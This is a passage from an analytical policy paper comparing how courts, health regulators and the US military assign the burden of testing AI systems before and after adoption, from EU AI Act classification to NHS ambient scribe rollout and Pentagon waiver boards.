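The city therefore did not have to explain its choice, and Peck did not require either side to test either method. Hyles could still challenge the city's results afterwards, but only if she had some sign that documents were missing.

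In disclosure, English courts ask a party that refuses to use the software to explain why. The theory of information-forcing defaults usually favours putting the burden on adopters, but here it supports the English rule because the refusing party is better informed. That party holds the documents, so it could run both methods on a sample and compare them, which its opponent cannot do. The courts would learn more if they also asked for this comparison.

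### Whether Chinese judges must answer to AI

China appeared to have a much stronger rule. *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen's 2022 article in the *South China Morning Post*, reported that AI had a role in every verdict. The article attracted attention abroad for also claiming that judges had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing whenever they rejected its recommendation. Such a rule would be a presumption for adoption at the user level, and would cover judgments rather than document sorting.

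The article was based on a journal paper whose lead author directed the information centre of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court. The paper's English version, *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), describes software that recommends laws and similar cases, helps to draft documents and corrects errors in them. It mentions no duty to consult the software or to explain rejecting its suggestions.

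Chen's figures are also stronger than those in the paper. Chen reported that AI had cut judges' average workload by more than a third, but Xu and colleagues wrote that the system can cut judges' clerical work by more than 30%. Chen also wrote that the system had saved citizens 1.7 billion working hours. Xu and colleagues put the saving at 200,000 person-years, which equals about 1.7 billion hours only if people work 24 hours a day, every day of the year.

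The claim about judges may have come from real duties to search for precedents. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2020), guidance issued in July 2020 required judges to look for similar cases in certain circumstances, such as when the legal principles were unclear or a court president ordered a search. If a party cited a Guiding Case, a precedent that the supreme court had formally selected, the court had to state in its judgment whether it had referred to that case and why. Courts could respond to other citations less formally. The Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People’s Court’s new guidance on similar case search* (2020) adds that this guidance had less authority than the supreme court's judicial interpretations.

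Later rules, translated by Wininger (2024) in *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*, expanded these duties by requiring courts to search a national case database whenever they hear a case. If a party relies on a case from the database, the court must respond in its written reasons. Use of the database also counts in evaluations of the quality of judges' work. This comes close to an adopt-or-explain rule, but it concerns precedents. A judge might use AI to search for them, but must give the explanation to the party that cited the case and doesn't have to explain ignoring the software.

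In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which bar AI from replacing a judge's decision, however advanced it becomes, and allow its results to be used only for reference. Users may decide whether to use it and may stop at any time. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated the principle in his annual report on 9 March 2026, saying that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). Zhu and Finder (2026) read the report the same way in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*.

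The press claim therefore overstates the national rules. The guidance in force when the article appeared required judges to search for precedents only in some cases, and it did not require them to obey a machine. The December 2022 text came later, so it does not establish what judges had to do at the time. Local practice is harder to establish. Xu and colleagues explain that courts at each level build many of their own systems, and one of them could have designed software that prompts judges for a reason when they reject a suggestion.

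Judges may also feel unwritten pressure to use AI. The 2022 Opinions let individual users decide whether to use it, but direct courts to build a fuller range of AI applications by 2025 and to have AI support for the whole judicial process by 2030. They also encourage software that warns of judgments departing from the usual standards. A judge who ignores the AI might have to explain why to a supervisor, even though the Opinions don't require an explanation.

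In Shenzhen, a system that helps judges to try cases went live in June 2024 and had been used in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). The city's intermediate court and three research institutions wrote a guide to AI agents, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026), which warns that judges could come to hold their core powers in name only. It calls for agents to stay in an assisting role and for responsibility to stay with whoever holds the power to decide.

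The Chinese rules on testing are broad and imprecise. Under the 2022 Opinions, the "relevant authoritative entities" must be able to examine, evaluate and register each part of a system, and courts should carry out ethical, compliance and security reviews. The Opinions do not specify how many cases to test, what error rate is acceptable or what result would stop deployment. Xu and colleagues report monthly monitoring based on 65 types of indicator, but many of these measure things like network capacity, numbers of users and time between breakdowns, so a system could do well on them and still recommend the wrong precedent.

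### Judges' own use of AI

Elsewhere, policies on judges' use of AI mostly concern generative AI, which writes text in response to instructions. They don't require judges to use it or to justify not using it. They differ in how favorable they are to its use and in what must happen before a judge may use it.

The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, is among the most welcoming. Judges, lawyers and litigants may use AI, and the court says that nobody should discourage them. California's rule 10.430, which took effect in September 2025, lets each court either ban AI or adopt a written policy by 15 December 2025. The rule covers court staff, and judges when they are not deciding cases. A separate advisory standard covers judges' decisions. In July 2025 the body that administers the US federal courts issued interim guidance that permits experiments with AI but warns against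 delegating decisions to it.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* announced guidance to replace a version from December 2023. The new guidance has more on misinformation, bias and the quality of datasets, and advises judges to tell litigants that they are responsible for any AI-generated information they present.

| Courts | Before anyone uses AI | After AI produces something |
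|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Users must understand the tool and what AI can do in general | Users must review the output thoroughly before submitting it |
| California | The court must adopt a policy that bars staff from entering confidential information into public systems | Staff and judges must take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct errors |
| US federal courts | Courts should consider adopting local policies | Users should verify the output independently |
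| England and Wales | Judges should understand the tool's limits and protect confidential information | Judges should check the output before relying on it |

California comes closest to a presumption against adoption, because a court there may not let its staff start using AI without a policy. But the court can satisfy the rule by writing one, and does not need to produce evidence about any particular tool. Illinois favors allowing AI, but a judge there who never uses it does not have to explain why.

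All four leave most of the testing to the user, who checks one output at a time. Checking can catch an invented case before it reaches a judgment, if the user does it. In July 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors, including false quotations. They later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that staff members had used AI and that the orders had gone out before the usual review.

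Checks of this kind also don't show how often a tool makes mistakes. Suppose it misstates the law in one summary in 200, and each of 100 judges reads 20 summaries a year. About ten summaries will be faulty, but at least 90 of the judges will see no errors and may reasonably conclude that the tool is reliable. Someone would have to collect the errors to see the pattern, and nobody is required to do so if the duty to check ends with the individual user.

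Courts have been stricter with the people who appear before them, but they differ on whether those people must disclose AI use. In September 2026, China's supreme court issued opinions requiring parties who use AI to prepare court filings to verify the laws and cases they cite and to disclose their use of AI (Zhao, *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*). Under the Illinois policy, lawyers are answerable for their filings, but courts should not require them to disclose AI use in a pleading.

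### The European Union's high-risk label

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems for courts as products. It classifies a system as high-risk if the provider intends it to help a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. Similar systems for settling disputes outside court are also high-risk. High-risk systems are legal, but a provider has to meet a set of requirements before selling one.

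A provider can rebut the label if the system poses no significant risk of harm, which includes having no material influence on the outcome of a decision. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
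- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles individuals cannot use this exemption.

The provider decides whether its system is exempt. It must document that decision before the system goes on the market and show the document to a national authority on request. The law as enacted in 2024 also requires an entry in an EU database. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. If the provider makes no case for an exemption, the high-risk requirements apply. This resembles Vought's rule for high-impact AI in US agencies, except that the seller writes the justification.

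The label plainly covers software that drafts a judge's reasons, but not software that removes names from judgments before publication, which has no effect on who wins. Tools that recommend similar cases, like those used in Chinese courts, are harder to classify. A provider could call the search preparatory, and the Act's preamble gives indexing and searching files as examples of preparatory work. But if the tool shows a judge five precedents out of fifty, its selection could influence the result.

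Providers do most of the testing for systems that keep the high-risk label. Before sale, a provider must test its system against measures and thresholds that it set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it. For judicial AI, the provider certifies its own compliance, and no outside body has to repeat the tests. Public bodies, including courts, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system, and must monitor the system afterwards. The Act therefore demands more evidence before use than any of the policies on judges' own use, but it largely lets providers choose the thresholds their systems must meet.

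The high-risk label depends on the purpose for which a provider offers a system, so it doesn't cover some court work. It doesn't apply when a law firm uses technology-assisted review for a client, because the firm isn't acting for a court. Nor is a general chatbot high-risk merely because a judge asks it about a case. But a court that formally adapted the chatbot for legal research could legally become its provider and be responsible for the testing.

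These requirements do not yet apply. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones it to 2 December 2027. Systems made for public authorities and already on the market have until 2 August 2030 under the Act as enacted. Until those dates, a court that wants evidence about such a tool has to ask for it when buying one.

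## What health system rules say

A company must show that a medical device is safe before selling it in the United States or Britain. This presumption against adoption is firmer than any that courts apply to their own software, but it covers only products that count as devices. A health service can push its hospitals to adopt software that no regulator has examined, as England's has done with ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes.

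### How a device reaches the market

In both countries, whether software is a device depends mainly on what its manufacturer intends it to do. Software for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease is a device unless an exemption applies.

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Manufacturers can sell most class I devices, such as elastic bandages, without FDA review beforehand. A new device with no equivalent on the market falls in class III, the strictest, until its manufacturer shows that it belongs in a lower class. The three main routes to market require different evidence.

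| Route | When a manufacturer uses it | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device has the same intended use, and any technical differences raise no new kinds of safety question and leave it at least as safe and effective |
| De Novo | No similar device is on sale, and the risk is low or moderate | General rules for devices, plus any special conditions, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
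| Premarket approval | The device is in class III | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |

IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina, took the De Novo route. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to give a diagnostic result without a doctor interpreting the image. Its manufacturer had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it correctly identified about 87% of the patients with more than mild damage and 90% of those without. A De Novo device can serve as the comparison for later 510(k) applications, and a rival system, EyeArt, reached the market that way in 2020.

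The FDA cleared nearly all the AI devices on its list through 510(k), a process that compares a new device with one already on the market. This comparison can be a weak test if the older device was itself cleared by comparison with an even older one. Manufacturers of image-reading software often submit results from stored images instead of a trial on new patients, which is relevant to the later record of recalls.

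*Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), explains how the British classes apply to scribes. Software that provides a diagnosis, or decisive information for one, belongs in class IIa or above, and an outside organisation called an approved body must certify it. Most other medical software belongs in class I, where the manufacturer itself declares that the product meets the legal requirements and then registers it with the MHRA.

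### Software that escapes device law

In 2016 the US Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including software for hospital administration and some decision support. Decision support is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals from instruments such as heart monitors;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline;
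- it makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient;
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on these conditions. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions generally remains a device, because clinicians do not have time to review its reasoning.

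Under the exemption, a manufacturer that explains its software's reasoning does not have to show the FDA that the recommendations are right, because the clinician is supposed to notice when they are wrong. That is realistic for a drug dose that a doctor can look up in a minute, but less so for a recommendation based on hundreds of entries in a patient's record.

The MHRA is stricter about recommendations and counts an AI scribe that suggests diagnoses as a medical device, even if a clinician reviews the diagnoses. It does not count a scribe that only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts a letter, or matches clinical codes to words that someone said, as long as a clinician checks the result.

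A manufacturer's advertising can change whether its product counts as a medical device. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only writes summaries is a device because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", while an identical scribe without that claim is not. A manufacturer can avoid device status by making no medical claims and designing the product to match, but not by adding a disclaimer while making medical claims elsewhere.

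### England's push for ambient scribes

NHS England at first kept unapproved AI scribes out. In June 2025 its chief clinical information officer told hospitals and GPs to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet its standards, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025). SSLMCs, a body representing GPs, told its members that any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least class I status. Anyone deploying a scribe also had to assess its clinical safety and its effect on data protection first. The hospital trust, practice or individual clinician would be liable for using a non-compliant product.

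This rule could stop a deployment. HSJ's *Trust halts launch of AI tool that lacked NHSE-required sign-off* reported that one trust had abandoned a trial of a major US supplier's AI scribe after concerns about its accreditation.

Shortly before the government published its 10-Year Health Plan in July 2025, Clover and Talora wrote in HSJ, a trade publication for health managers, that they understood trusts would have to adopt AI scribes or explain how they would achieve comparable efficiencies. The standard for refusing would have been fairly exact, since doubts about the notes' accuracy would not have been enough. Clover and Talora did not name their sources, and they warned that the plan was still changing at the last minute.

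The chief executive of the Leicester and Northamptonshire hospital group had already gone further, announcing that by April 2027 staff would spend no time on a task that digital tools could do "better, quicker or to the same standard". The policy would therefore favour software even where it only matched the standard of staff's work.

The national rule was weaker than the report had suggested. NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework*, published on 24 October 2025, told providers that they "should deploy ambient voice technology (AVT) at pace", with due regard to a national registry of suppliers. The boards that plan local services must help GPs deploy scribes and ensure that they use the time saved to see more patients. The clauses on scribes do not require a trust to explain a refusal, name anyone who would judge the explanation, or set a penalty for doing nothing. They also set no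 deadline, whereas the framework gives trusts until 2028/29 to adopt the core products of a national data platform.

The direction to deploy is therefore a strong preference rather than a true presumption, although NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* later described organisations as "directed" to deploy. Refusing could still be difficult, because the framework requires trusts to raise productivity by at least 2% a year and regional officials review their plans. A trust without scribes would have to find the savings elsewhere. This is close to what Clover and Talora predicted, except that the trust would have no formal procedure for setting out its safety concerns.

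The registry opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers, according to Healthcare Management's *Ambient voice technologies*. The NHS call for suppliers had required class I status and a current assessment against NHS digital technology standards. But suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only "preliminary completion checks" on their submissions and endorses none of them. A trust that consults the registry is therefore relying mostly on suppliers' accounts of their own products.

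On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published its guidance on scribes, and the heads of the MHRA and of NHS England's technology directorate wrote to trusts about it. Their letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), confirmed that some scribes are not medical devices and that trusts "remain responsible" for deploying them safely. It asked boards to assure themselves about staff training, incident reporting, monitoring and their contractual rights when a supplier updates its AI model. It also announced national support for adoption, starting with outpatient clinics.

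On the same day, NHS England dropped the class I requirement from its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. However, an appendix still describes summarising with generative AI as likely to make a product a medical device, which contradicts the regulator's position.

The change removed less testing than it might seem, because class I manufacturers had always certified their own products. Its larger effect comes after sale, because a supplier whose scribe is not a device no longer has a device manufacturer's legal duty to monitor its product in use.

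### The evidence that scribes save time

The case for adopting AI quickly is that doctors spend much of their day typing while patients wait months to see them. The main English evidence comes from *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a study by GOSH DRIVE, the innovation unit of Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital. The unit tested an AI scribe made by Tortus in stages, first without patients, then in 48 simulated consultations with actors, and then in a pilot with 11 clinicians in real clinics. The final stage ran from May 2024 to April 2025 and included hospitals, a GP practice and the London Ambulance Service.

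In that stage, observers at five sites timed 104 clinicians, first in 1,122 ordinary appointments and then in 1,068 with the scribe. The median share of an appointment that clinicians spent talking to, listening to or examining the patient rose from 70.0% to 86.5%. Appointments became about 8% shorter, and clinicians reported less mental effort.

NHS England describes this as a 23.5% increase in time spent interacting with patients, but that figure is the relative rise in the share of the appointment spent that way. If a 20-minute appointment followed these averages, time with the patient would grow from 14 minutes to about 16, or roughly 14%.

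The researchers did not randomise the clinicians. Each worked first without the scribe and then with it, so training, practice at being observed or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the gain. The earlier stages also give reason for caution about the size of the effect, because consultations were 26% shorter with actors but no shorter in the pilot with real patients.

The largest financial claims are based on a single emergency department, where time spent on documentation fell by 51.7% and clinicians saw 13.4% more patients per shift. GOSH DRIVE projects capacity gains worth £658 million if every emergency doctor in England used the technology. It scaled up the department's estimated annual gain of £5.4 million for 90 staff to 11,055 doctors, assuming that doctors would use 80% of the time saved to see more patients and that other departments would benefit equally.

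The study provides much less evidence about errors. In the pilot, assessors found no consistent improvement in the quality of notes and letters, and they disagreed so much that the researchers stopped scoring quality in the final stage and relied on surveys and interviews instead. The study therefore gives NHS England a reasonable estimate of the benefit of each use, but not of how often a note contains a harmful mistake.

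### The safety objections

Patients have found some of those mistakes. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage, but the scribe dropped the word "null" and the patient was told they had the condition. Another scribe replaced a drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. These cases show that such errors get past clinicians, but not how often, because nobody counted the correct notes.

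HSJ (2026) found that the MHRA received only five reports about scribes through its Yellow Card scheme in the year to May 2026. This is poor evidence that the products were safe, because the scheme's website listed only three of the 23 suppliers then on the registry when HSJ checked. The MHRA added the other 20 after HSJ asked about them.

Doctors' leaders object mainly to the line the MHRA has drawn. A scribe that summarises has to select what is important enough to include, and a later doctor may base a treatment on the summary. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians argues that such software supports clinical decisions "in all but name", and that clinicians and trusts will now bear more of the responsibility for its errors. The college wants scribes to do more, including helping doctors to order tests, and fears that a serious failure would lead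 to much tighter rules later. By contrast, *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), from the technology industry's trade body techUK, welcomes the clarity of the guidance.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, has opened an inquiry into AI scribes in hospitals. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says adoption is accelerating before anyone fully understands the safety implications, and that national work has focused on efficiency. The inquiry should report in summer 2027, well after the national rollout has begun.

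### Who must test a scribe

Several parties must check something about an AI scribe that only writes summaries, but none has to measure how often it is wrong before it is used with patients.

| Party | Duty | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Prepare a clinical safety case, as for any digital product in the NHS | How many notes to test and what error rate is acceptable |
| NHS England | Check that suppliers' registry submissions are complete | Whether the evidence in them is any good |
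| Trust or GP practice | Prepare its own safety case and list of hazards, then monitor the scribe using data that it analyses independently of the supplier | How large the audits should be and what result should stop deployment |
| Clinician | Review and approve every note | How much time to allow for this |

Trusts are therefore responsible for most of the testing. NHS England advises them to ask suppliers for evidence on errors and omissions, and to check that an AI scribe works with different accents. It also limits pilots to four months, and suppliers must meet its requirements during pilots too. A trust could test a scribe thoroughly by following this advice carefully, but if hurried it could complete the paperwork using the supplier's figures.

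Many trusts may lack the staff to do better. When HSSIB investigated electronic prescribing systems, it found that individual trusts were again managing most of the risk. HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* reports that many trusts lacked the skills, resources or support to assess that risk properly, and that lessons often spread through informal networks.

Small separate tests also waste effort. An audit of 300 notes will usually miss an error that affects one note in 1,000, but ten trusts that used the same scribe and pooled their audits would probably find it. Only a central body is likely to organise such pooling across the 27 scribes in use in England. NHS England plans a centre of excellence that will gather evidence from trusts, but it has not required trusts to wait for the results before deploying scribes.

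In September 2026 a government-appointed commission on AI regulation wrote in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that any health technology "has to prove its worth". English policy on AI scribes asks for that proof mainly from the organisations it is urging to deploy them.

### Insurers and the algorithm's word

The clinician's duty to approve each note is a presumption at the user level that nobody should rely on the software's output until a person has accepted it. Several US states have applied a similar presumption to health insurers, which use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary and therefore covered.

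California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer may use AI in its reviews, but the AI must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, not just group data. The insurer must review the tool's performance periodically and let state regulators inspect the tool. The requirement for a human decision covers only denials, delays and changes, so software may still approve a treatment by itself.

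Later laws differ in how much influence they allow the software. Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, prohibits denials based solely on AI. Texas is stricter. Since September 2025, its reviewers may not use an automated system to make an adverse decision even in part, although they may use one for administration and fraud detection. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity and exercise independent judgment. Maryland has passed a law similar to California's. Federal rules for private Medicare plans require insurers to consider the individual patient's circumstances instead of following an algorithm alone.

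A rule requiring human review protects patients only if the reviewer examines the claim. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account of how its system worked. Doctors had signed those denials, so a law requiring only a signature would not have prevented them. The California and Arizona laws require more than a signature, but neither sets a minimum review time or a maximum rate of wrongful denials.

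Patients can more easily catch these errors than errors in their notes, because an insurer has to tell them about a denial and they can appeal. But KFF, a health policy research organisation, has found that people with federal marketplace insurance appeal fewer than 1% of denied claims, so a fault in an insurer's software could affect many patients before appeals revealed a pattern.

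## What military rules say

In England, one public body regulates medical devices and another urges hospitals to adopt software. The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, both regulates and promotes its own use of AI. Its rules require senior officials to approve certain weapons that choose their own targets before those weapons enter service. In January 2026 its secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to remove whatever was slowing the adoption of AI.

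### The strategy of January 2026

Much of the AI strategy memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 encourages AI adoption, but four clauses change what happens when somebody refuses or delays.

| Subject | When the clause applies | What follows | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | An official refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office | The official must justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days | What counts as a good reason, and what happens if the official stays silent |
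| Exercises | An exercise or experiment does not "meaningfully" include AI and autonomous systems | The department's director of cost assessment reviews its funding | What "meaningfully" means, and whether the organisers may explain themselves |
| New models | A company releases a new AI model to the public | The AI office must arrange with suppliers for the armed forces to be able to deploy it within 30 days | How much testing has to fit into the 30 days |
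| Waivers | A requirement slows an AI project | A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive it, unless a statute imposes it | What the project must show, and how long the waiver lasts |

Only the data clause is an adopt-or-explain rule. The under secretary can settle a refusal or refer it to the deputy secretary, the department's second-in-command. The clause covers data, not the decision to deploy a system. It could help testers as much as developers, because both need real records. It also gives an officer who knows that a maintenance database is full of errors a reason to put that in writing.

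Exercises that don't use AI risk losing funding under the exercises clause, which puts their budgets under review without providing a chance to explain the omission. The clause could also leave the department with less evidence, because learning whether AI helps a headquarters plan faster requires comparable exercises without it.

The Department of War's 30-day clause requires an arrangement that "enables" deployment of the latest models within 30 days of release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It does not require units to use a new model or soldiers to justify ignoring its advice. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) slightly overstates the clause by describing it as a requirement to adopt the models within that time. The paper also attributes a one-month deadline to a presidential order of June 2026, the White House's *National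 Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), but the order's published text calls only for advanced models "without delay".

Even the weaker version is hard to reconcile with existing checks. Before software can run on a military network, an official has to accept the security risk by granting an authorisation to operate. This routinely takes three to six months or longer, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for managers of military AI projects. Thirty days is long enough for some useful tests. A team that checked 100 outputs a day would get through 3,000, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one output in 1,000. But the security checks and the design of the test have to fit into the same 30 days, and a new 30-day period begins when the supplier releases its next model.

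Hegseth also told the AI office to measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding is to depend mainly on use and effect on missions. If a unit stopped using a tool because of its mistakes, the tool's score would fall, which is useful, but nobody has to count the mistakes or record why the unit stopped.

A less noticed clause requires managers who buy AI to insist on modular designs, so that the department can replace one component without rebuilding the system. If that works, a commander could swap out a faulty model quickly, and early use would be less risky than when the buyer is stuck with what it bought.

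### The power to waive a test

Hegseth lists authorisations to operate and "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate. In a speech at SpaceX's headquarters, he said the department would now treat such barriers as "operational risks", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The memorandum tells officials to weigh risks as if they were at war, and to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth does not define alignment, which usually means how far an AI system pursues what people intend it to.

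That ranking is fixed in advance, but it should vary by system. A scheduling assistant that fails one time in 200 wastes a few hours. Software that misidentifies vehicles at the same rate could kill people, and a two-month delay might do little harm by comparison.

Formally, the board leaves the burden with adopters, since a testing requirement applies until the board waives it. A project that wants to skip a test still has to ask, but its request can now succeed more easily. The project does not have to show that the test is unnecessary, and anyone who defends the test has to argue against the secretary's own ranking of the risks. The memorandum also does not require the written finding and yearly recertification that a civilian agency's waiver needs.

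The White House's June order tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. Agency heads can make exceptions, but each may last no more than a year, and the agency head must report it in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The order therefore requires a clearer record for keeping such a company than the January memorandum requires for waiving a test.

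There is a good case for waiving some requirements. Courtney points out that each service sets its own standard of evidence for AI, and that a system certified by one "carries no presumptive weight" with another. If the Navy adapted Air Force software for predicting aircraft engine faults to work on ships' turbines, its testers could ignore everything the Air Force had learned and start again. It makes sense to repeat some tests because a ship's turbine differs from a jet engine, but repeating the rest adds delay and finds few new faults.

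Courtney doubts that the board is the right remedy, because it deals with obstacles one at a time and only after they have caused delays. He would prefer a standing certification process that requires more evidence for riskier systems. The board could also waive safeguards worth keeping. For example, a testing manual that Courtney cites requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, so that a model cannot pass because it was trained on the test data. That rule is department policy, and no statute specifically protects it.

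*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a 2026 law article from George Washington University, argues more broadly that the memorandum treats oversight and speed as a straight trade-off and turns oversight from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate away. It also objects to two new contract terms. Suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, which moves responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. They must also meet benchmarks for "model objectivity", which contracting officers have no method for assessing.

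The first charge is a little too sweeping, since Hegseth also ordered continuous field experiments and told the AI office to set criteria for robust ones. The article's point about staff is harder to answer. Retirements, buyouts and job cuts have reduced the number of people who buy and check systems, just as the memorandum asks them to exercise more discretion. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. If nobody is free to run a test, it won't happen, even without a waiver.

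The "any lawful use" term has already caused a dispute. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026 because the company refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon has a fair argument that elected officials, rather than a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. But the supplier often knows best where its model fails, so its refusal can alert the buyer to the model's limits. If the contract rules out refusals, the buyer has to find those limits by testing.

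### Weapons that choose their own targets

The older rule for autonomous weapons puts the burden on the people who want them. The Department of Defense issued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

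Weapons covered by the directive need two approvals in addition to the ordinary weapons review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. A second approval is needed before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. If the officials do not respond, the weapon is not approved, so this is a true presumption against adoption.

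The directive also requires the department to test a weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. If the weapon's software changes, testers must check it again, which matters for systems that learn. The directive doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, but testing against adaptive opponents is a stricter standard than anything in the rules for courtroom software or ambient scribes.

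Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles to defend a ship or base. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need", but not the legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole.

It is unclear whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. The outlet inferred that either no proposal had met the conditions for review or the department had waived it. Developers may also have avoided designs that would have triggered the review, in which case the rule would have deterred them without producing any test results. The Pentagon later declined to comment when DefenseScoop (2023) asked about particular weapons.

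Congress has since passed a law requiring the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The notice must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is expected to last. The law does not include the review requirement itself.

The directive is therefore department policy, and the Barrier Removal Board's power to waive "non-statutory requirements" is, as written, broad enough to cover it. In practice the board would probably send such a case to the deputy secretary, who outranks the under secretary in charge of the board and already has the power to waive the directive under its terms. If the board acted alone, its lawyers might argue that it had no duty to notify Congress, because the waiver would not be issued under the directive.

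A larger gap concerns software that recommends targets but leaves the decision to strike to a person. Kane and Chaudhry recount that in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through a targeting platform called Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Such software normally falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, even when people have little time to check its suggestions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes a definition that covers software as well as munitions, provided the software can select and engage targets by itself. The House Armed Services Committee would go further and extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

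The White House's June order gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger failures in weapons the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry.

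*S. 4682* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Mark Kelly, would write requirements for human judgment into law. Small Wars Journal reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee then accepted an amendment by Kelly to its annual defence bill that would codify the directive, and sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. If Congress enacts the amendment, the board will lose any power it has over the codified parts.

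### Tests that only Congress can remove

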